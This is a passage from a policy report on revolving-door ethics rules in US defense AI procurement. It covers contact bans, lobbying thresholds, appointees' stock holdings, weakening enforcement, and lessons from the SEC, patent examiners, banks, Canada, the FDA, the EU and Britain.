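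Critics can point to failures, including the start-ups' drones in Ukraine that Toh and Ayoub described. In September 2025 an Army technology official warned in an internal memo that a prototype battlefield communications system from Anduril, Palantir and other companies was "very high risk", because the Army could not control who saw what or verify that the software was secure. Reuters reported on the memo that October. Anduril said the memo was out of date, Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, and the Army said the review had helped it deal with the weaknesses.

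The Army case gives some support to both sides. The Army got a prototype quickly and improved it, as advocates of speed would hope. But it found the problems because an official looked for them before wide use, and Hegseth told the department to remove "blockers" that include this kind of security approval.

The 2025 cuts caused none of these failures, and most came to light through testing or combat that the cuts didn't affect. Evidence against the cuts would be a system that passed a shortened review and then failed in a way the old review would probably have caught. Outsiders are less likely to hear of such a case now that fewer independent testers write reports for Congress.

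### Who will audit the AI companies?

While the Pentagon was loosening its own rules, the White House asked AI companies to accept some outside checks. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). These steps implement the September 29 White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). The commitments are voluntary, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

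The accord is a poor substitute for military testing. Palantir and Anduril are not among the six companies, and an audit of a company's safety controls would not show whether a targeting system works in a particular war. The companies also have to choose their auditors a month before the January 31, 2027 deadline for the minimum standards those auditors will use to check internal controls.

Nothing made public so far appears to bar a firm of former officials from doing these audits. The federal rules on contractors' conflicts of interest apply to companies working for the government, but these auditors will work for the AI companies. A strategic advisory firm could therefore audit a company it also advises, or a competitor of one of its clients, unless the AI company objects or the January standards forbid it.

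Such firms would also have an advantage in some of the work, because an auditor examining how the military uses a model may need a security clearance, and many former senior officials have one. Specialist AI testing groups understand the models better, but fewer of their staff are likely to have clearances. No advisory firm is known to have sought or won one of these contracts, though outsiders might not find out if one did.

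## What do US ethics and lobbying rules cover, and what do they miss?

The main US rules on the revolving door restrict whom a former official may contact and which decisions a serving official may take part in. They mostly do not restrict the private advice that strategic advisory firms sell. The day after leaving the Army, a general may tell an AI company which Pentagon office has money and how to approach it.

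### Bans on contacting the government

The central law is section 207 of the federal criminal code. The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*, current to November 2026, contains four main bans on contacting the executive branch on someone else's behalf in order to influence it:

- **For life:** former employees may not do this about a specific contract or case that they worked on personally and substantially.
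- **For two years:** they may not do it about specific contracts or cases that were under their responsibility in their last year, even if they never worked on them.
- **For one year:** senior officials, including all generals and admirals, may not seek any official action from the department where they served in their last year.
- **For two years:** cabinet secretaries and a few others may not seek action from their old department or from top appointees anywhere in the executive branch.

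The one-year ban may not cover a former official's whole department, because the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees executive branch ethics rules, can treat parts of a department as separate agencies. The Army, Navy and Air Force count separately, so a retired Army general may be free to call the Navy. The ban also has an exception for purely scientific or technical information, which could let a former official explain how an AI model works if the agency has approved a procedure for it.

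Congress last amended section 207 in 2018, when it removed a paragraph about a health care payment board. None of the four bans stops a former official from advising a client who then contacts the government.

Congress bars former senior officials from helping a foreign government influence US decisions for a year after they leave office, even from behind the scenes. Richard Olson, a former ambassador, pleaded guilty in 2022 to doing this for Qatar. No equivalent rule covers advice to an American drone maker.

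A second contact ban, Section 1045 of the 2018 defense act, applies only to the Pentagon. It covers the whole department, so it also bars a former Army general from lobbying the Navy. According to the Department of Defense's *Prohibition of Lobbying Activity by Former DoD Senior Officials* (2020), the ban lasts one year for one- and two-star officers and two years for three- and four-star officers. Senior civilians face similar limits.

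Section 1045 has several gaps. It restricts lobbying of political appointees, generals and admirals, but not of colonels or career civilian executives. Former officers may submit bids, answer written questions and ask for a meeting, as long as the request contains no pitch. Inside Political Law (2018) noted that they may also lobby Congress. Congress set no penalty for violating the section.

The rules treat behind-the-scenes work oddly. A retired general may not help a client prepare to lobby the White House about a Pentagon contract, but may help the same client prepare to lobby the Army secretary about it.

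### When a former official needs advice before taking a job

Under the Procurement Integrity Act, a former official who managed or helped award a contract worth more than $10 million may not take pay from that contractor for a year. Congress extended this rule to the flexible prototype agreements that many AI companies use. The rule still allows the former official to work for a company that only invests in the contractor.

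The other rule, section 847 of the 2008 defense authorization act, covers senior officials who worked on large purchases, as well as program managers and contracting officers. Before taking pay from a Pentagon contractor within two years of leaving the department, they must ask an ethics lawyer for a written opinion on what they may do in the new job, and the contractor may not pay them unless they have asked.

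An opinion letter is advice about the law, not permission to take the job. The Pentagon keeps the letters but does not routinely publish them. A former official who joins an advisory firm with no Pentagon contracts doesn't need a letter, even if all the firm's clients are Pentagon contractors.

Congress is stricter about foreign employers. Retired officers need approval from the Pentagon and the State Department before working for a foreign government, and the departments sometimes refuse.

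### The lobbying threshold and the lost ethics pledge

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a person counts as a lobbyist for a client only if the client pays them, they make more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of the time they spend working for that client over three months. An outside firm doesn't have to register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less for lobbying in a quarter.

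The 20 percent test is easier to stay under for people who do a lot of other work for the same client. An adviser who spends 100 hours in three months on a client's strategy and 15 hours calling officials on the client's behalf does not count as a lobbyist, but one who spends five hours in total, two of them on calls, does. An adviser who makes no calls does not have to register, however large the fee.

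The Lobbying Disclosure Act doesn't count calls to lower-ranking officials as lobbying contacts, though these officials often run software trials. It also doesn't cover telling clients whom to call, which is how WestExec describes its work.

For a few years, President Biden's 2021 ethics pledge held his senior appointees to stricter rules after they left government. It extended the one-year contact ban to two years and barred them for a year from helping others lobby the officials they could not lobby themselves. The pledge came closer than any other recent federal rule to covering shadow lobbying.

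President Trump revoked the pledge in January 2025. The Office of Government Ethics then dropped the section on the pledge from its annual survey of agencies.

Presidents of both parties have revoked their own ethics pledges. Trump's first-term pledge barred appointees from lobbying their former agencies for five years, but he revoked it in his last hours in office in 2021. Bill Clinton had also revoked his pledge shortly before leaving. Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors* describes each recent pledge as a reflection of the president's philosophy of government. A president can revoke a pledge at any time, so its restrictions may end while former officials are still doing advisory work, which can continue for decades.

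### Conflicts of interest in office

Section 208 of the criminal code bars people still in government, including special government employees, from working on a particular matter that affects their own finances. The same rule covers the finances of a spouse, minor child, business partner or outside employer, and of anyone with whom the official is discussing a job, but not those of an adult child. Congress has not changed the law since 1994, so the text in the U.S. Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009) still applies.

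The reach of the ethics rules depends largely on the term "particular matter", which covers contracts and regulations aimed at a small group, such as safety standards for makers of armed drones. Broad policy, such as a shift from manned aircraft to drones, may not count. The lifetime and two-year contact bans are narrower still, because they apply only to particular matters that involve specific parties.

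Officials with a financial conflict of interest can recuse themselves, sell the asset or get a waiver. An agency may grant a waiver if it decides in writing, beforehand, that the interest is too small to affect the official's work. The terms are easier for members of federal advisory committees, who can get a waiver if the need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. The public can request a copy of either kind of waiver.

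An official may generally own up to $15,000 of a publicly traded company's stock and still make decisions about the company without a waiver. Private shares, which make up most of the holdings in defense AI start-ups, don't qualify for this exemption.

Top officials file public financial disclosure reports, which give asset values in broad ranges and usually name clients who paid them more than $5,000 a year. Other officials whose work could create a conflict of interest file confidential reports, which only ethics staff see.

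Most part-time advisers file confidential financial disclosures. The Office of Government Ethics' *Results from the Annual Agency Ethics Program Questionnaire*, which covers 2025, counted 33,470 special government employees. Agencies required 26,660 confidential reports from them and only 248 public ones. Three agencies employed 95 percent of these advisers, and few of them are likely to be involved with military AI. But the same confidentiality rule applies to the few who are, so the public can't see their holdings.

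### Three invented people

The rules are easier to follow through examples, so suppose that three people change jobs on the same day.

General Morris, who helped choose an AI company's targeting software, retires from the Army with three stars and joins an advisory firm that has no Pentagon contracts. Ellen Price is a senior civilian at the Pentagon, at a level where section 1045's restrictions last one year. She led the team that picked a drone maker for a $50 million contract, and she joins a venture fund that owns part of the company. Tom Baker, an investor in AI start-ups, becomes a special government employee and serves on a Pentagon advisory committee for 20 days a year.

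| Person | Day one | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, at an advisory firm | May advise clients and lobby Congress. May not contact the Army for them, or lobby generals and appointees anywhere in the Pentagon | May contact Army colonels and career civilians about new business, but still not lobby generals or appointees | May lobby anyone, except about the software contract he worked on |
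| Price, at a venture fund | May choose investments, coach start-ups and share in profits. May not contact her old office for them or take pay from the drone maker | May contact her old office about new business and take the drone maker's pay | May lobby about anything except the drone contract |
| Baker, on a Pentagon committee | Keeps his job and shares, and may advise on broad strategy. Must stay out of particular matters affecting his holdings unless he gets a waiver | Leaves the committee and may lobby the Pentagon immediately, except about specific matters he worked on | The same limit continues |

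Morris can earn his full fee from the first day. The bans mainly mean that someone else has to make the calls. He can write the script for a colleague's call to his former deputy, as long as the colleague doesn't present the message as coming from him. His firm doesn't have to name the client, and he doesn't need an opinion letter.

When Price began discussing the job, she had to notify an ethics official and stay out of matters affecting the fund. Senior officials across the government filed 3,568 such notices in 2025. After leaving, she may profit from Pentagon contracts that the fund's companies win, including from her old office. The rules bar her from calling that office for a year, and Eliet-Doillet's study of start-ups suggests that awards from a former official's office tend to be delayed about as long.

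Baker faces the fewest limits. He has served fewer than 60 days, so the one-year contact ban doesn't apply to him when he leaves. While serving, he may lobby the Pentagon for his companies about contracts he hasn't worked on as an adviser. An ethics rule also lets committee members discuss matters that affect their employer's whole industry, though that exception doesn't cover shares they own. Outsiders can't check whether he follows these rules, because his report is confidential.

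### How appointees handled their shares

Michael Obadal's nomination as Army under secretary shows how much of the outcome depends on negotiation. Obadal had worked at Anduril for two and a half years. In May 2025 he held $250,000 to $500,000 in vested shares and an amount in the same range in unvested shares, according to Breaking Defense (2025). He planned to keep his vested shares, but in an April letter published by the Office of Government Ethics (2025), he promised to stay out of particular matters that would affect his finances.

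Ethics lawyers disagreed about Obadal's plan to keep his Anduril shares. One told The Intercept (2025) that Obadal would comply with the law if he kept to his agreement and stayed out of anything involving Anduril. Richard Painter, an ethics counsel to President George W. Bush, said that Obadal could sell the shares on the private market and that the Bush White House would have refused to send him to the Pentagon.

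Painter also expected the recusal to be "pretty broad", which would have been a practical problem for the Army as well as an ethical one. Anduril sells drones, software and headsets, so its second-ranking civilian might have missed many of the Army's main technology decisions.

Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote a letter demanding that Obadal, the nominee for Army under secretary, sell his Anduril stock (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Demands Army Under Secretary Nominee Divest Stock Holdings in Anduril*, 2025). Obadal told senators that his ethics agreement set out his restrictions and recusals. In August he revised the agreement and promised to give up all his Anduril equity. The Senate confirmed him by 51 votes to 47, and he took office on September 22 (Minadeo, *Obadal steps into Army under secretary role, sheds Anduril stocks*, 2025). The law would have let him keep the shares,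 so he most likely gave them up because of pressure from senators, which officials who don't need Senate confirmation don't face.

In June 2026 Obadal bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of SpaceX stock on the day the company went public, according to NOTUS's *An Army Under Secretary Purchased Stock in a Major Defense Contractor*. An Army spokesperson said that the purchase was well below the legal exemption, that Obadal had no dealings with SpaceX, and that he was in full compliance. SpaceX has no Army contracts, though it does billions of dollars in business with the rest of the Pentagon. A holding this small is unlikely to sway anyone. POGO's Dylan Hedtler-Gaudette objected on principle, calling it "ethically untenable" for officials to invest in companies that do business with their agencies.

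David Sacks relied on ethics waivers when he advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 as a special government employee, not a full-time appointee. In March, the White House counsel granted him a waiver for cryptocurrency, noting that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, had already sold more than $200 million in related holdings, at least $85 million of which was his. A second waiver covered AI.

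That November, The New York Times reported that Sacks still had stakes in at least 449 companies with ties to AI. The count is broad, since many software companies now describe themselves as AI businesses. His spokesperson said that the claim of a conflict was false, that Sacks had followed the rules, and that government service had cost him money.

The dispute over Sacks is partly about what counts as an AI company. Section 208 does not define the term, so an agency can exclude a software maker that critics would include. The waivers gave outsiders a public explanation of why he could work on AI policy, which they could then dispute. If he had relied on recusals alone, there might have been no such document.

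Officials can also take time to sell their holdings. A Cerberus spokesperson quoted by IBTimes UK said that Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, had divested his stake in Cerberus and its funds, and that two ethics offices had approved administrative services in advance. Painter still saw "at least a perception of a conflict" because the general in charge of the Golden Dome missile shield reports to Feinberg.

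Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, now runs the federal personnel office. NOTUS includes him in a list of officials who made notable trades or deals in 2026 but doesn't describe his. Selling shares is a standard way to remove a conflict, so an official can make many trades while complying with the rules. Full-time officials who must sell can usually defer the capital gains tax, but special government employees can't, which gives investors like the hypothetical Baker another reason to keep what they own.

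### How often anyone enforces the rules

Warnings about enforcement have grown since 2025. Dylus-Yukins and Payne wrote the main critique, *The Erosion of Agency Ethics Programs* (2026), for Campaign Legal Center, a group that campaigns for stricter ethics rules. It compares the government's 2025 figures with earlier years.

| Measure, whole executive branch | 2025 | Earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Waivers of the conflict law for employees | 249 | About 120 a year, 2021 to 2024 |
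| Possible violations referred to the Justice Department | 141 | About 56 a year under Biden |
| Public disclosure reports missing | 418 | 110 in 2024 |
| Special government employees' public reports filed | 82 percent | 100 percent in 2024 |
| Chief ethics officials who were political appointees | 20 percent | 14 percent in 2024 |

Some of these figures are less alarming in context. Agencies grant waivers before officials act, so a waiver doesn't excuse a crime already committed. The rise in waivers could mean that agencies became more lenient, that more appointees arrived with investments, or both. The 418 missing reports were about 1 percent of those due by December 31, and some may have arrived later.

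According to the government's figures, the Justice Department declined 121 of the 141 referrals and accepted eight, with 12 still undecided. Dylus-Yukins and Payne write that it declined 94 percent of all 141, but that rate applies only to the decided cases. The Treasury made 81 of the referrals, and the other agencies together made 60, about the same as in a normal year under Biden. Prosecutors also turn down cases for ordinary reasons such as weak evidence, and agencies disciplined or corrected the employee in 75 of the referred cases.

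More worryingly, agencies lost the equivalent of 274 full-time ethics officials in a year, leaving 2,186, and the White House went from 18 ethics officials to four. Section 208 depends on these officials because only they see the confidential reports. Agencies reported no one to the attorney general for failing to file a public report. Campaign Legal Center's *The Lack of Ethics Enforcement in Government Provides the Blueprint for Reform* adds that Trump removed the head of the Office of Government Ethics and many inspectors general.

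Prosecutions for breaking the contact bans have long been rare. The Office of Government Ethics' *Conflict of Interest Prosecution Surveys Index (by Statute)* lists ten cases under the one-year ban since 1990 and 27 under the lifetime ban. The office's 2024 survey lists none under any part of section 207. People may be obeying the bans, which is plausible because a former official can legally advise a colleague who then makes the call. Violations may also be hard to detect, because a friendly phone call leaves little evidence and the person who receives it has no reason to complain.

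### Proposed reforms and the fear of driving people away

Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed the broadest changes. Her Anti-Corruption and Public Integrity Act would expand the definition of a lobbyist to include many more people paid to influence government, which could cover advisers who never contact officials themselves. Her Department of Defense Ethics and Anti-Corruption Act would bar the largest contractors from hiring senior Pentagon officials for four years. Congress has passed neither bill. The second might do little about defense AI, because its hiring ban would not cover advisory firms or young start-ups.

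The usual objection to stricter rules is that they would keep able people out of government. At a 2023 hearing with Warren, Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, warned against "making service so much a sacrifice that we drive away" people the country needs (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Public Integrity and Anti-Corruption Laws*, 2023). In its written testimony, the Pentagon said that rules written only for the Pentagon can be "counterproductive".

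Both senators overstated their evidence. Warren described the 1,700 or so former officials in GAO's count as using their Pentagon contacts for industry, but GAO counted jobs and did not measure whether people used their contacts. Scott argued that the current rules were working because the government screens retired officers and turns some down. The press reports he was responding to were largely about work for foreign governments, which requires approval, so they are poor evidence about advice to American companies, which does not.

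The objection that longer bans hurt recruitment is strongest for people in mid-career. An AI engineer considering two years at the Pentagon before returning to a start-up could reasonably turn down the job if the law then barred them from half the industry for four years. The objection is weaker for a three-star general at the end of a long career, who has a pension and has already served. The military would therefore probably lose little talent if a longer ban applied only to the most senior officials.

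Section 207 already addresses part of the objection. The Office of Government Ethics may lift the one-year ban for certain senior positions if the ban causes an agency undue hardship in hiring and lifting it would not create a risk of undue influence. Congress could attach the same exception to a longer ban, and agencies' requests for it would then show how often they have trouble hiring.

Broad policy is harder to cover by widening the definition of a "particular matter." If every discussion of drones counted, an adviser with a diversified portfolio might have to stay out of nearly everything. POGO prefers a general ban on officials owning and trading stocks, which would remove the financial interest. In July 2026 the House passed a bill that would stop members of Congress and their immediate families from buying individual stocks, and the bill is pending in the Senate. Bills to cover top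 executive branch officials have not reached a vote. A ban on listed stocks would also miss the main problem in defense AI, where many of the stakes are in private companies and venture funds.

A disclosure rule is needed for advisory firms' secret clients. When Warren and Scott asked Lloyd Austin about Clarion's clients, they could cite no law requiring him to name them. POGO has urged the Pentagon to publish its ethics opinion letters, but no law requires that either. Publishing them would still reveal nothing about the clients of firms that don't need such letters.

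Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, such as a planned takeover or a product that competitors don't know about. A disclosure law could let firms delay naming a client, or exempt work unrelated to government. The objection that disclosure would hurt government recruitment is weak here, since former officials could still take jobs at these firms. Some might earn less if clients prefer to stay anonymous, but that wouldn't hurt the government's ability to hire.

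Warren introduced a bill in 2025 that would apply more of the ordinary ethics rules to special government employees, the category that includes part-time advisers. It has not become law. Publishing all 26,660 confidential reports would heavily burden scientists who review grants for a few days a year, and some would probably quit. A narrower rule could require public reports only from advisers on military purchasing and strategy. Some investors would turn down those advisory roles, but the Pentagon could still ask them to testify.

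Toh and Ayoub of the Brennan Center want stronger checks on how the military buys and uses AI. They object that even basic information about which systems it is adopting, and whether they work, is often hidden from Congress and the public. Ethics disclosures would be much more useful alongside that information. Someone who learned that a general advises a drone maker could then check whether the Pentagon bought the company's drones and how they performed in testing.

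Congress has not moved consistently toward more disclosure. Warren said at the 2023 hearing that the previous year's defense act had ended a requirement that the Pentagon's inspector general report on parts of the department's ethics compliance. She also said she had narrowly defeated a proposal, backed by the Pentagon, to weaken lobbying limits on its former officials.

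## What have other sectors and countries tried, and did it work?

Banks, drug regulators, accounting firms and foreign governments have all had versions of the revolving-door problem, and most of the remedies proposed for defense AI already exist elsewhere. Few governments checked afterward whether their rules improved decisions. The evidence is better on how officials behave when they expect to leave. American patent examiners seem to have been lenient with the law firms that later hired them, while government securities lawyers who left for specialist law firms had been tougher than their colleagues.

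### Do officials go easy on future employers?

An official who hopes for a private job may be tempted to do a possible employer a favor, but may also work harder, because companies pay for skill too.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, tested which incentive wins at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 percent of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages collected, whether the Justice Department also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

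The SEC lawyers who left for firms that often defend clients against the agency had been the toughest enforcers. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialization in this work, rather than one of middling specialization, was associated with 28 percent higher damages in the lawyers' SEC cases, a 6.8 percent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings, and a 7.4 percent higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the firms had been rewarding lawyers for leniency.

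But the study covers only cases the SEC filed, and a lawyer who wanted to please a law firm could do so less visibly by never filing one. Enforcement was also weaker on some measures when the lawyers the specialist firms later hired had worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or joined firms with many SEC alumni. Those lawyers' moves look most like a general's move to a strategic advisory firm, though most of the study's other tests of this kind pointed the opposite way. *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"* (Hayes 2015) discusses how hard it is to measure a lawyer's incentives and an agency's toughness. Michael Smallberg of POGO told The New York Times (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*) that he did not dispute the findings but doubted that one study could track every effect.

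The evidence on patents is stronger and less comforting. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and the law firms that filed them. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical unit, so examiners can't simply choose a favorite firm's easy cases. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them.

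Patent examiners who later left for jobs at firms also granted 6.2 to 11 percent more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, where they might plausibly have looked for work. The favoritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left also favored firms near their old universities, while those who stayed at the patent office did not. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 percent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that examiners were approving weaker inventions.

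Differences between the jobs of SEC lawyers and patent examiners could explain the results. An SEC lawyer works in open court, where winning builds a reputation. A patent examiner makes thousands of small decisions that supervisors mostly approve with little scrutiny, and the law firm on the other side may be the only party that notices them. A Pentagon engineer who scores a software trial in private is in a position more like the examiner's.

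Even so, Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results alone don't justify limits on where officials can work. Such limits could discourage talented people from becoming examiners, and the hope of a better job later may make examiners work harder.

### Cooling-off periods

Three well-known bans outside US defense differ most in who pays for a violation.

| Rule | Who it covers | What it stops | Penalty |
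|---|---|---|---|
| US bank examiners, since 2005 | Senior examiners who led oversight of a bank | Pay from that bank for a year | Removal from the job, a fine, or both |
| US auditors, Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 | Auditors who become a client's chief executive or a top finance officer | Their old firm's audits of that client, if they worked on its audit in the year before | The accounting firm loses the client |
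| Canada, since 2008 | Ministers and their staff, senior civil servants, top military commanders and, since 2010, members of Parliament | Most paid lobbying of the federal government for five years | A fine of up to C$50,000 |

Congress wrote the bank rule after a Senate inquiry into Riggs Bank, which had hired the examiner who led its supervision. The one-year ban applies to anyone who served as the bank's senior examiner for at least two of their last 12 months at the agency, according to eCFR's *One-year post-employment restrictions*. They cannot be paid by the bank as an employee, officer, director or consultant, and regulators must act against examiners who break the rule (Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005)). From January 2017, the Federal Reserve extended the ban to more of its staff, including deputies and team leaders, but not to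 examiners who oversee several unconnected banks, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Extends Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2016).

The most useful part of the bank examiner rule for defense AI is its treatment of consultants. A former examiner who joins a consulting firm counts as a consultant to a bank they examined if they work directly on that bank's business. Under a similar rule, General Morris, the invented officer who chose an AI company's software and then joined an advisory firm, could not advise that company for a year, though he could work for the firm's other clients.

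It is unclear whether the ban improved bank supervision. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that most earlier studies of bank examiners did not find that banks had captured them, but those studies did not compare examiners with and without a ban.

The auditor rule came out of the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hired many people from its auditor, Arthur Andersen. Accounting firms have a strong reason to watch where their staff go, because they can lose a client over a single hire. The Pentagon equivalent would bar a company for a year from contracts with an office whose head it had just hired. Companies would then check before hiring, and prosecutors would not have to prove what anyone said on the phone. But the military might lose its best supplier because of one hire, and where only two or three companies can do the work, it would probably grant exceptions.

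The rule's effect on audits is difficult to isolate because Sarbanes-Oxley changed so much else about accounting at the same time.

Canada bans former ministers from lobbying for five years, the longest such ban, but its rules share the main gap in the American ones. Former ministers may advise clients on whom to call from the day they leave office. Former officials who work directly for a company may also lobby, as long as it isn't a significant part of the job. A former minister could therefore open a firm like Lloyd Austin's Clarion Strategies within months of leaving office.

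Enforcement looks more practical in Canada than in the United States because Canadian lobbyists must file monthly reports of conversations they have arranged with senior officials, which makes an illegal call more likely to leave a record. In 2016 an Ontario court convicted a former adviser to Prime Minister Stephen Harper of lobbying during the five-year ban that applied after he left office. There is little evidence on whether the ban improved decisions or discouraged people from joining the government, partly because it took effect across the whole government at once and left no comparison group.

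Data on American executives suggests that retired officers could find work elsewhere if a ban kept them out of defense companies. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) summarizes a study of the 6,430 directors and executive officers of S&P 500 companies. Of these, 495 had worked in government, including 83 from the military, the largest single source, and 30 from the Defense Department. Only 128 of the 495 had stayed in the sector they dealt with in government, and more than a third had moved within two years.

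The study counts only people who reached the top of very large companies. A lieutenant colonel who knows drone software has fewer job options than a four-star general whom a bank wants on its board, which is another reason to keep the longest bans for the most senior people. The study instead recommends varying the rules by the agency a person leaves and the private job they take.

### Recusal and waivers at the drug regulator

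The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts whether new drugs are safe and effective. The members fall under the same criminal conflict-of-interest law as the Pentagon's part-time advisers, and before each meeting the FDA reviews their finances and decides who may take part. It publishes the waivers it gives for direct financial conflicts. It does not publish the cases where it let a member attend despite ties that could merely look like a conflict, according to testimony from the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group (CSPI, 2024).

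Because the votes are public, researchers can check them against members' finances. Pham-Kanter (2014) did this for 1,379 members and 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She compared members with no financial ties, members with ties only to the company seeking approval, and members with ties to both that company and its competitors.

Members with ties only to the company had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor that independent members had. If an independent member had a 50 percent chance of voting for the drug, a member with such a tie would have about a 60 percent chance. For members who served on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds ratio was 4.97, which would raise the chance from 50 to 83 percent. Members with ties to both the company and its rivals showed no clear bias.

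The payments may not have changed anyone's mind, since companies tend to recruit doctors who already like their drugs. But the FDA can still use the pattern to predict whose votes will tend to favor a company.

Biased votes may seldom decide the result. A 2006 study found that none of the final results in 221 meetings would have changed if every member with industry ties had sat out (*Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, Los Angeles Times). In Pham-Kanter's data, the median share of members with a conflict at a meeting was about 13 percent, and a minority that small can rarely swing a vote (*How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, Milbank Memorial Fund, 2014). The CSPI witness, who used to work at the FDA, also studied votes there from 2008 to 2014 with colleagues and found no link between votes and the unpublished appearance conflicts, though their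 sample was small.

The FDA can also ignore its advisory panels. It followed them in most cases between 2010 and 2021 but consulted them less over time, and when the two disagreed, the FDA favored approval more often than the panels did, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. Controls on advisers' conflicts of interest do less good if officials can stop asking for advice. Hegseth had even more freedom than the FDA and replaced an entire advisory board.

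Advisory panel members can also have financial ties to industry through the organizations they represent. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to panel members from advocacy groups that drug companies help fund. A think-tank scholar on a Pentagon panel could likewise receive less scrutiny if industry helps fund the think tank.

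Pham-Kanter's finding about rival companies is weak evidence about broad advice, which is most of what the Pentagon's boards give. An FDA panel considers one drug at a time, and approval usually hurts that drug's competitors, so a member paid by all the companies has little reason to take sides. The Defense Policy Board doesn't vote on which drone to buy. A recommendation to buy more drones and fewer manned aircraft could benefit every drone maker in the portfolio of an investor like Marc Andreessen, whose firm has invested in several.

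### Disclosure, and how it can backfire

Disclosure is part of nearly every policy on conflicts of interest, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency*. It costs little to administer and doesn't bar experts from advising.

The largest American experiment is a federal database, public since 2014, of payments from drug and medical device makers to doctors and teaching hospitals. It covers meals, speaking fees, research money and ownership stakes. When it opened, the medical historian David Rothman predicted that doctors might become less willing to take the money, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund. Companies still report billions of dollars in payments a year. Few patients seem to look up their own doctors, but reporters and researchers have used the data heavily.

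In the database of payments to doctors, the company that pays files the report. This could matter for defense AI, where advisory firms keep their client lists secret. A similar law would make Pentagon contractors report what they pay former officials and the advisory firms that employ them. It would miss start-ups before their first contract, when they most need an adviser, unless it also covered companies bidding for prototype work.

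The European Union encourages lobbyists to register by limiting who can meet officials. Commissioners and their senior staff are supposed to meet only registered lobbyists. Consultancies on the register must name the clients they lobby for and report the fees in broad ranges. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors found that the meeting rule covered only the most senior staff, so unregistered lobbyists could still meet the people who draft the rules. The Commission has since extended the meeting rule to its managers.

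A Pentagon version could require companies to register before meeting officials who control purchases. Copying the European rule exactly would do little, because WestExec describes its work as telling clients whom to see, and the clients attend the meetings themselves. Companies would therefore have to name on the form the advisers who helped them prepare.

Disclosure can also make advice worse. In an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people guessed the value of a jar of coins that they could see only briefly from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look sent them a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate and others when it was high. Some guessers knew their adviser's incentive.

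Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden incentive to push the guess up suggested about $20, and those whose incentive was disclosed suggested about $24. The guessers allowed for the disclosed bias, but by too little, so their guesses were less accurate than when the conflict was hidden.

Cain and his colleagues suggest that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, and that some feel the warning frees them to push harder. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports later experiments that tested both explanations and found that showing people the biased advice beside unbiased advice was a remedy.

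Other laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps, especially when advisers face feedback or penalties. But *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that it works best in experiments where the adviser is obviously lying. Doctors who take industry money, however, usually believe their own advice, and most retired generals probably do too.

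The coin guessers had no other information, whereas a Pentagon buyer has test results, competing bids and a staff. Disclosure is therefore most likely to backfire when a commander takes a call alone or someone reads only one article. Michèle Flournoy told readers of Foreign Affairs that she advised Rhombus Power, but they could not tell how much to discount her praise of its software. An independent assessment of the software alongside her article would have helped them more than a longer disclosure.

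### Review before the move in Britain and France

The United Kingdom asks people who leave senior government jobs to seek advice before taking an outside job within two years. Until October 2025 the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) handled ministers and the most senior officials, and departments handled everyone else. ACOBA could recommend a delay or a lobbying ban, and in rare cases it advised people to turn a job down. People who set up their own consultancies had to seek advice on each new client, which is more than the United States asks of a former defense secretary.

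ACOBA could not enforce any of this. Eric Pickles, a former chair, told members of Parliament that the regulator was "dead in the water" (Markson, *Revolving-doors shakeup*, 2025). The government closed it on October 13, 2025 (*ACOBA's closure*, 2025). The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards now handles former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission handles senior civil servants and special advisers, who are political appointees. Stuart (2025), who leads the commission, presents the change in *Advising on exits* as making one body responsible for entry and exit.

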